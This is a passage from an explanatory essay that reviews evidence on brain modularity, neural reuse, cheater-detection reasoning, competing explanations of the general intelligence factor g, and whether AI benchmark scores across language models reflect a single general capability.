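Only the two negative correlations were statistically reliable, so this is another double dissociation, though a modest one. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the differences between patients. The study left out anyone with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, so it provides little evidence about very severe damage to the language areas. Among the 44 patients with frontal damage, the two correlations were closer, at −0.26 and −0.09.

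A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a standard test of pattern puzzles. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, and damage on the right did more harm than damage on the left. Since language is on the left in most people, this also suggests that language is not what makes people good at these puzzles. But the link to frontal damage alone fits less well with the idea that the whole multiple-demand network matters, because that network includes parts of the parietal lobes.

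### How separate is the language network?

Linda Drijvers, Steven Small and Jeremy Skipper object to the way researchers identify and study the language network in a letter, *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025). They call it circular to define the network by its response to language and then test the same areas for selectivity. They also say that averaging over thousands of points in the brain hides the variety within and outside the network, and that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is very different from talking to someone.

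The charge of circularity is mostly mistaken. Areas chosen because they respond more to sentences than to made-up words could still have responded to arithmetic or music, so their selectivity is a real finding. But the charge has some truth, because the network is more uniform partly as a result of researchers removing an area that did not fit. Fedorenko and colleagues used to include an area in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, but dropped it after finding that it responded strongly to meaningful things other than language and had weaker links to the other areas.

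Drijvers and her co-authors are also right that understanding language takes more than this network. The network responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a coherent passage, so other areas must track how the sentences of a story connect.

Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, had 52 people read sentences and made-up words under several of six sets of instructions. Some instructions only required people to press a button, while others required them to answer questions about the meaning or judge whether the content was positive or negative. The language network responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words under all six sets of instructions. The multiple-demand network responded to sentences and made-up words alike once people had a task to do.

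The language network therefore meets several of Fodor's criteria for a module, including a narrow domain, its own circuitry and characteristic breakdowns. It less clearly meets his criterion of mandatory operation. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the network's activity dropped substantially when a demanding visual task distracted people from the words. None of these experiments tests encapsulation, the criterion Fodor thought mattered most.

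The multiple-demand network poses a different problem for Fodor. He expected general thinking to have no particular location in the brain, because a process that can draw on everything a person knows should not need its own area. The evidence suggests that people do have general-purpose machinery, as he thought, but that it occupies definite places. However, an area that is active during hard puzzles is not necessarily where people form their beliefs.

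### Can cortex change its job?

Experiments on animals that lack a normal sense seem to show that cortex is very flexible. In a well-known series, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets and redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the relay station that normally sends sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of these cells responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, which is typical of visual cortex.

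The team then trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. After the researchers destroyed the normal visual route on the rewired side, the animals could still recognise a light. They largely lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so they had been using that cortex to see.

The rewired cortex has a less orderly map of line angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets only had to detect a light, not tell one angle from another. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, conclude that the auditory cortex did not take on a new function. They think auditory and visual cortex have similar wiring and already do similar things with whatever signals arrive. Sur's team had suggested much the same. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which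 has a different structure.

This interpretation still supports much of the general-purpose view. If two areas do similar things to different inputs, much of the difference between seeing and hearing comes from the inputs. But the evidence supports this only for the early sensory areas, so it does not show that all cortex follows one learning rule, an idea that also appears in arguments about how suddenly AI could improve.

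Blind people provide a more natural test. Many read Braille at about seven characters a second, and some echolocate, using echoes to find their way around obstacles. Early studies found that Braille and complex sounds activate the primary visual cortex of blind people, which in sighted people is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In one experiment, blind Braille readers made twice as many errors when magnetic pulses disrupted activity at the back of their brains.

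Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had become a touch area. Pulses there impaired performance more than pulses over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if the pulses worked by disrupting touch. Pulses to the visual cortex also disrupted blind people's ability to process word meanings, and the effects of such pulses spread beyond their target. Later work found that most of the unusual activity occurs in higher visual areas, some of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people.

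These higher areas also seem to keep their usual subject matter in blind people. One area responds when sighted people see bodies and when blind people feel a model of a hand. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people who had been blind from an early age to recognise simple drawings of faces that a device had turned into sound. The sounds activated their left fusiform face area.

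Deaf cats show the same pattern. Some of them locate things at the edge of their vision better than hearing cats do. When researchers temporarily switched off a higher auditory area by cooling it, the cats lost this advantage. That area normally helps to locate sounds, so it was still processing location. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the cats' vision.

Two kinds of medical case also suggest limits on the brain's flexibility. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children who had been unable to see since birth, some as old as 12, and the children could see something immediately and were fooled by the same illusions as other people. This would be surprising if touch or hearing had taken over their visual cortex. Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth are left with lifelong impairments. Some develop normal language with the right side of the brain,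 but the areas they use already play a smaller part in language in most people.

### One area with several uses

The philosopher Michael Anderson draws a different conclusion from scans of healthy adults. He argues that most regions of cortex take part in many tasks from different domains, because evolution and learning keep putting old circuits to new uses, a process he calls neural reuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of the standard examples: the fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area helps people recognise actions, put them in order and imagine movements.

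How specialised the brain looks depends a lot on the size of the regions studied. Broca's area seems to have many functions when studied as a single region, but the 2012 scans found a language patch next to patches that respond to many kinds of hard task. The exact position of these patches varies from person to person, so averaging many brains blurs them together, which may account for some of the evidence for reuse.

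Activity can also mislead, because an area may respond to a task without being necessary for it. For example, the language network responds somewhat when people judge the meaning of pictures, yet people with severe aphasia do this as well as people without it. To support his claim, Anderson needs evidence that damage to one area impairs the several tasks it supposedly serves.

However, some brain networks are used for many different tasks, such as the multiple-demand network. Some researchers have also described an "intuitive physics" network, which helps people predict how objects will move. *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, a 2026 study, found that areas that respond preferentially to intuitive physics also responded more strongly when people had to remember more locations on a grid. People with stronger responses remembered the locations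 better.

Sharing also complicates the study of brain damage. Almost any test draws on both general and specific abilities, so an injury to general-purpose areas can look like the loss of a particular skill. For this reason, Woolgar and colleagues had to remove the influence of fluid intelligence from verbal fluency scores. *Cognition disconnected*, another 2026 study, found that controlling for general ability changed the maps of which brain areas matter for specific abilities.

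### Innate modules or a shared way of learning

An adult's face area might be inherited. It might also have come to specialise in faces because it received many of them, with the cortex learning in the same way everywhere. Both explanations predict the same adult brain and the same selective deficits after an injury. Researchers can tell them apart only by changing what a young brain experiences or by examining it before it has had much experience.

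*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers raised monkeys for a year without letting them see a face. The monkeys' carers wore masks, and screens hid the other monkeys. At the end of the year, they had brain areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but no face areas. They preferred looking at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys prefer faces. Even after they began to see faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised monkeys.

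Brains can develop specialised areas for things that evolution could not have prepared them for. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas for those symbols, in similar places in each monkey. Children who played a lot of Pokémon developed areas for its characters, and people who can read have an area for text that illiterate people lack.

These results are hard to reconcile with an innate face module that only needs time to mature, but the cortex does not start out uniform. Newborn monkeys already have orderly maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of a scene. Cells that represent the centre of the field respond more strongly to small, curved shapes, and those that represent the edges respond more strongly to long, straight ones. Arcaro and Livingstone argue that responses to faces develop in the central part of the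 map because faces are full of curves and animals look directly at them.

Newborns provide the best evidence that some specialisation is innate. Newborn monkeys prefer to look at face-like images. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, reports that the brains of human babies one to four days old respond selectively to a face-like pattern, and that the response seems to come partly from the cortex. Arcaro and Livingstone argue, however, that early responses may reflect simple features such as round shapes. In tests with still pictures, macaques show a brain area that responds more to faces than to other objects only at about 200 days of age.

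Even if someone who had never seen a face preferred faces, that would not prove the preference was innate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition program on pictures with every face removed. Some of its units still responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than in a program that had seen faces. The program had no evolved face module that could explain this, so learning about other objects was apparently enough to produce these units. But the program isn't a model of a monkey, which did need to see faces.

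The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that modules are an outcome of development, and for faces and reading the evidence now favours that view. Language is harder to judge because nobody can raise children without it. *Functional specialization for language processing in inferior frontal regions during early childhood* reports that toddlers already have a left frontal area that responds to clear speech but not to how demanding another task is. By that age, however, they have heard a great deal of speech, so experience could have produced the specialisation.

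### The four-card problem

Most of this evidence concerns perception and language, which Fodor already considered modular. Massive modularity also needs evidence of specialised reasoning, and the best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back.

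The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number on its back. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that five of Wason's first 128 students got it right. Of all 128, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A. In later studies the success rate has usually been about 10%.

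Now suppose the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. The logic is the same, but most people immediately choose beer and 16. Success rates on problems like this are typically 65% to 80%.

Cosmides and Tooby attributed the difference to a mechanism that evolved to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cooperation would not have lasted among our ancestors if they could not spot cheats. Familiarity with drinking laws can't be the whole explanation, because people also did well on invented rules, such as one that allowed only men with a tattoo to eat a certain root. When Cosmides reversed a rule of this kind, so that looking for cheats gave the logically wrong answer, most people still looked for cheats. *Adaptive Memory*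 adds that people are better at spotting deliberate cheating than accidental violations.

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed a different explanation in 1995. They argued that people work out what the rule implies as they come to understand it, stop when they have found something relevant enough, and choose the cards that relate to it. On this account, people do not reason about which cards could break the rule. A rule about vowels and even numbers most easily brings to mind a card with both, so people choose A and 4. A rule about drinking brings to mind an under-age drinker, so they choose beer and 16.

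If this is right, people should also do well on problems that don't involve cheating, as long as the forbidden combination is easy to imagine and worth knowing about. Sperber and his co-authors tested this with a story about a machine that had been printing the wrong letter on the back of some numbered cards. The manager repaired it and said that it now followed the rule. More than half of the participants chose the right cards, although the problem was again about letters and numbers and there was no cheater to catch.

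This explanation covers more of the results than a cheater-detection module does, and it relies only on abilities that people already need to understand one another. It does not rule out the module, since a mind with one would find cheating especially relevant. Deliberate cheating is also usually more important to know about than an honest mistake, so both accounts can explain that finding.

*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* tested whether the supposed module works automatically. People doing a second task at the same time did as well as usual on the cheating version, whereas performance on other versions depended on how much mental capacity they had to spare. This result is consistent with both a module and the relevance explanation, because understanding a sentence is also largely automatic.

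Success on the cheating version could also come from experience, since children grow up surrounded by rules about what they may do and on what conditions. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that AI language models, which have no evolutionary history of trading favours, also reason more accurately when a problem's content supports the logical inference. A system can therefore reason better about some subjects than others without an evolved module for them, although the models may have picked up the pattern from the human writing they learned from.

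## Is there one general ability behind human test scores?

Brain scans and reasoning puzzles help show how a typical mind works, while research on intelligence studies the differences between people. Its best-known finding seems to favour a general ability. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared how the pupils of a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in music, and in a test of telling apart two notes of almost the same pitch. He measured the agreement between each pair of rankings with a correlation, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

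| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, so the table is an early example of the positive manifold. Musical talent even correlated more strongly with Latin and Greek (0.63) than with the ability to tell pitches apart (0.40). Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he did not try to work out what it was.

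Spearman's evidence was thin. His pitch results came from only 22 pupils, and he adjusted his correlations upwards for measurement error. At a village school, the adjusted correlation between intelligence and the ability to tell sensations apart was 1.01, although no correlation can exceed 1. Researchers at Columbia University had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between students' marks and their results on laboratory tests. Spearman replied partly that university students are too similar in ability for the link to be visible.

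Later studies have found the positive manifold with many kinds of test and in many populations. Spearman's claim that a single factor explains all of it turned out to be wrong, because larger sets of tests contained correlations that one factor could not account for, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists now usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability in the middle, and *g* at the top.

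### How to calculate the general factor

The usual first step is to find the first principal component, the weighted average of the test scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose many people take five tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.4. People who score one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average on one test will then score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above average on each of the others.

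1. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the five tests have a total variance of 5.
2. Add up each person's five scores. The tests all correlate equally, so none deserves more weight than another.
3. Work out the variance of this sum. Each test contributes 1, and each of the 20 ordered pairs of tests contributes 0.4, which makes 5 + 20 × 0.4 = 13.
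4. Divide by 5, so that the component is on the same scale as a single test. The result is 2.6.
5. Compare this with the total variance. The first component carries 2.6 / 5 = 52% of it.

If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. Five tests with no correlation would give 20%, and twenty tests that correlate at 0.4 would give 43%, so a percentage means little without the number of tests. For Spearman's table, where the average correlation is 0.61, the formula gives about 68%.

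Factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, would give 40% for the same five tests. Each test would correlate with the shared factor at about 0.63, the square root of 0.4. The principal component's figure is 12 percentage points higher because the component is an average of the tests, which includes some variation specific to single tests.

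*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Shalizi thinks that about a third is more typical. Differences in method and in the number of tests may explain part of the disagreement. The factor is fairly stable across sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that the general factors from independently built sets correlate with one another at more than 0.95.

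*g* also predicts school results, job performance, income and health. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary et al., 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that general ability at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall exam performance at 16. The link with job performance is weaker. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) put its correlation with ability tests at 0.31, well below the older estimate of 0.51. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variance in job performance.

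None of this shows that *g* is a single thing in the mind. Shalizi points out that an index combining intelligence, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life better than *g* does, but nobody would think it measured one underlying quality.

He also shows how easily a general factor appears. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the leading factor must correlate positively with every test. When he generated a thousand tables of random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. The important question is therefore why the correlations are positive.

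### Is g a cause or a summary?

One possibility is that all the tests measure the same thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares tests, on this view, to cheap thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to the temperature. An economic index, by contrast, summarises the performance of many companies but does not cause any of them to do well. The same kind of statistical analysis can produce either a measure of a common cause, like temperature, or a summary, like the index.

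Those who think *g* works like temperature have suggested that it could be the speed of information processing, working memory, control of attention, brain size or the efficiency of the cells' energy supply, among other things. Most of these correlate somewhat with test scores. But more than a century after Spearman, researchers have not agreed that any of them is the common cause.

### Thomson's many small abilities

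In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a common cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, which he called "bonds", and each test uses some of them. Tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds.

Suppose that there are 1,000 bonds, that each test uses 400 of them at random, and that a person's score on a test is the total strength of those 400. Any two tests will share about 160 bonds, so the correlation between them will be about 160 / 400 = 0.4. The first principal component of five such tests will therefore account for about 52% of the variance, as in the earlier example, although there is no general ability. Only about ten of the 1,000 bonds will be used in all five tests.

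Shalizi simulated this with 1,000 people who each had 2,766 independent abilities. Each of 11 tests drew on between 232 and 882 of those abilities. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance in the scores in one run, and 29% on average over a thousand runs. The scores in that one run also passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Shalizi considers this the model's biggest problem, because scores from real intelligence tests fail that statistical test.

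The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to the theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, although they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and backwards are similar tasks, but they correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas losing many randomly scattered bonds should impair everything a little. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that all the facts behind these objections are solid. The brain damage objection applies mainly to the version of the theory in which bonds are scattered randomly, since related bonds could instead be close together in the brain.

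Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes a deeper objection. Because any bond can contribute to any test, he thinks Thomson assumed general intelligence at the start and merely cut it into pieces. He is partly right. In the example above, the total strength of a person's 1,000 bonds correlates with each test at 0.63, as the shared factor does, so this total is a good general quantity. But it is only a total, because strengthening one bond would not strengthen the other 999, and no part of the mind acts as *g*.

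The two theories are therefore very hard to tell apart from test scores. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary found that Spearman's model and a modern version of Thomson's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

### Abilities that help one another grow

A third explanation is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. Biologists call this kind of mutual benefit mutualism.

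van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed their mathematics from the study of ecosystems. Suppose that biologists survey some lakes and find that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plant. They could calculate a general factor of lake quality, but they would not need to believe in a single cause, because the fish, plants and water affect one another. In the model, each ability *x*ᵢ grows according to this equation:

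d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first part makes the ability grow at a rate set by *a*ᵢ and level off at *K*ᵢ, the limit it would reach unaided. The second part adds up the help from all the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ equals *K*ᵢ plus the sum of *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over all the other abilities.

Suppose two children would each reach a limit of 60 in reasoning without help from other abilities, but one has a vocabulary limit of 100 and the other 60. If each ability adds a quarter of its level to the other, the first child's reasoning ends up at about 91 and the second's at 80. The difference comes entirely from vocabulary. Across many such children, the two abilities would correlate even if their limits were unrelated.

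The effects can be much weaker than that. If five abilities have limits that vary independently and by the same amount, each ability needs to add only about 12% of its level to each of the others for every pair to correlate at 0.4. The first component then again accounts for 52% of the variance.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that *g* is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism implies that the correlations should strengthen gradually during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that he was wrong about what the model implies. Mutualism does explain why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly, which is harder to explain if *g* is a fixed quantity present from the start.

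### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. They replaced his unspecified bonds with two kinds of mental process. Some handle particular material, such as words or spatial layouts. Others, called executive processes, control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Many tests require executive processes, so they account for much of the overlap between tests. But there are several of them, and no single process is necessary for every question on every test.

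The theory also treats each kind of process as a separate hurdle. Suppose a puzzle needs both spatial skill and control of attention, and someone has a 90% chance of meeting the spatial demand and a 50% chance of meeting the attentional one. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%, so weak control of attention limits performance on almost every task.

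This helps explain why working memory and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems are so closely related to *g*, since both depend heavily on controlling attention. The brain's multiple-demand network is a natural place to look for the executive processes. But Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not yet specify what these processes are or how they relate to one another.

The theory has an unusual place in the dispute over modules because it includes general-purpose machinery, as Fodor expected, but denies that there is a single general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues think that common causes, overlap and mutual help may each contribute to the positive manifold.

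### Do other animals have a general factor?

A general factor found in many species would be less likely to be a product of schooling or of how people design intelligence tests. Krakauer notes that researchers have reported one in mice. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed such studies in animals and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but cautioned that a statistical factor alone does not establish it.

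Later work makes the case look weaker. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks and found an average of only 0.185. By the formula above, the first component of five such tasks would still account for 35% of the variance, compared with 20% for unrelated tasks. A study can therefore report a general factor in animals even when their abilities are only weakly related.

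The low average is not conclusive, because animal experiments often measure each ability with only a few trials, and measurement error lowers correlations. Even a strong general factor in mice would not show whether one general ability is behind human test scores, because a mouse's abilities, like a person's, could overlap or help one another develop.

### Does training one ability improve the others?

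Experiments that change an ability are more informative than correlations. On the common-cause reading, *g* is an ability inside each person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) explains that, on this reading, the benefits of *g* carry over from one task to another. If training raised *g*, people should therefore improve on tests they have never practised.

Working memory is the obvious ability to train, because it correlates strongly with *g*. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined results from 87 publications. People improved at the tasks they practised and at similar memory tasks, but they did not reliably improve at reasoning, reading or arithmetic more than people who had done some other activity. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019)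 pooled several meta-analyses of different kinds of training. After correcting for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found that the average effect on abilities unlike those trained was zero.

These brain-training results do not rule out a common cause. The cause might be a biological property of the brain that practice can't change, and practice might only teach people tricks for particular tasks. The results do count against the idea that working memory is the common cause and that these programmes enlarge it. At least one of those two claims must be wrong.

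Practice effects are also a problem for a simple version of Thomson's theory. If practising one test strengthened all 400 of its bonds equally, any other test would gain 40% as much, because it uses 160 of the same bonds. Researchers do not find an effect that large. Practice must therefore mostly improve something the tests do not share.

Mutualism fits the evidence a little better, because the effect of one ability on another can be weak. In the example with five abilities, raising one by ten points would eventually raise each of the others by just under two. A short training study could easily miss such a small effect, especially in adults whose abilities have largely stopped developing. But effects this small also make the theory hard to test.

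### How narrow is expertise?

Experts practise for years rather than weeks, and their skills are often surprisingly narrow too. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, collects the evidence:

- Neurologists do poorly when they diagnose heart patients.
- Radiologists, who spend their careers searching images for small abnormalities, are no better than other people at finding the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.
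- Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are in random places.
- When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, the best players found it hardest to adapt. Expert accountants similarly had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

Kilov explains this by comparing a pocketknife with a corkscrew. The pocketknife is useful for many jobs, but it will never open a bottle of wine as well as the corkscrew, which is useless for almost everything else. As a task gets more demanding, fewer responses are good enough, so an expert's knowledge has to fit the task more closely.

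He uses this evidence against *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), in which David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their main example is the inverse square law, a single idea that describes how gravity, electric force and sound all weaken with the square of the distance. They contrast such understanding with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which can do many things but have a separate method for each. They also point out that people can learn a new task from a few minutes of spoken instruction, whereas monkeys need long training by trial and error.

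Kilov replies that people seldom reason in this way. In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that attacked along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found it. In another, the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, and all of them found it.

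Kilov argues that human competence consists mostly of many separate skills with few connections between them. In his view, experts look flexible because they have met so many situations before and learned a response to each one. He concludes that an AI system made of millions of specialised modules could also count as generally intelligent, since denying this would exclude most human achievement as well.

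The evidence supports Kilov about finished skills, but it is less convincing about the ability to acquire them. The neurologist who can't diagnose heart patients could have trained as a cardiologist instead. Building so many specialised skills might require a very general ability to learn. The tumour experiment also suggests that people can often use an analogy once someone points it out, and that the hard part is noticing it. Kilov accepts that scientists sometimes transfer ideas between fields, as they did with the inverse square law.

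Narrow expertise is also compatible with the positive manifold. People who learn quickly may become better than average at the skills of several professions if they study them, even if practising one profession doesn't make them better at another.

### Why a modular mind can have a general factor

*g* describes how people differ, while modularity is about how each person's mind works. When *g* accounts for 52% of the variance in a set of tests, that does not mean it produces 52% of any one person's performance. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, where the amount of practice may explain why some people play better than others but not how anybody chooses a move.

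Thomson's theory shows how a modular mind could produce *g*. If the bonds are specialised modules and every test needs many of them, scores will correlate because the tests share modules. Shalizi thinks this fits what is known about the brain better than a single general ability does. In *Neural reuse and human individual differences*, Rabaglia and Marcus (2010) similarly treat the positive manifold as evidence for Anderson's theory of neural reuse.

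The positive manifold rules out one kind of modular mind, in which each test depends on a single module and the strength of each module varies independently from person to person. The correlations between tests would then all be close to zero. Since they are not, either the tests rely on some of the same mechanisms, or something affects many mechanisms at once, or the mechanisms help one another develop. A mind could have many modules in any of these cases.

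## Do AI benchmark scores show one general ability?

Researchers have also applied Spearman's method to AI, treating language models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions. Benchmark scores correlate positively across models, more strongly than human test scores do across people. As with people, this correlation has several possible explanations, but with AI there is another, which is that nearly every new model is better than the old ones at nearly everything.

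### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on twelve tests of common sense, reading, factual knowledge and mathematics. They selected these by removing near-copies from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people.

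The correlations are so strong partly because the tests were long and similar. Half of the tests had 300 questions or more, so luck affected the scores less than on a human test. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Nine of the twelve tests also took their questions from one large multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Three knowledge tests from that exam correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, so they declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

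Later studies used other models and tests:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten widely used benchmarks.
- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at 19 parts of a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work. Zhu counted a model separately for each setting of how long it reasons before answering.
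- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a more varied set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.

The table shows how much of the variance the largest dimension accounted for in each study. It includes a result from David Krakauer, who also studied how the general factor in AI changed over time.

| Study | Data | Share of the largest dimension |
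|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 models and settings, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks from 2023 or later | about half |

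The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and numbers of tests. Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from the scores of similar models. But every study found one dominant dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also reports one, which accounts for almost 70% of the variance in another collection of scores.

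Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A coding test is therefore almost as good a guide to a model's rank in mathematics as a second mathematics test.

### How many dimensions are there?

The number of further abilities that researchers find depends on their rule for counting them. A lenient rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test does. A stricter rule keeps only factors larger than those that appear in random numbers. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the lenient rule and a target for the total variance explained. Zhu's own data gave one factor under either rule.

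The results also depend on how scores are assumed to relate to ability. Kearns found his dominant factor by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When he instead assumed an S-shaped relationship, in which scores change little near the bottom and top of the scale, he found two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the change mainly to information about each model's size, which he had also added. But when he used the S-shape without that information, the figures were 41% and 37%, so the S-shape seems to have caused the change.

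To test whether extra dimensions help prediction, Zhu hid the scores on each of the four professional-work benchmarks in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors' advantage disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, which predicted less well overall. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not quite all of them.

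### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, which by mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. No single benchmark could replace the index for long, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how the index links tests that different models took. If one model took tests A and B, and another took tests B and C, their results on B allow a comparison. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts scores with this equation:

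score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The equation predicts a score of 50% for a model with a capability of 2, 73% for a model with 2.5 and 88% for a model with 3. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Ho and colleagues fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark.

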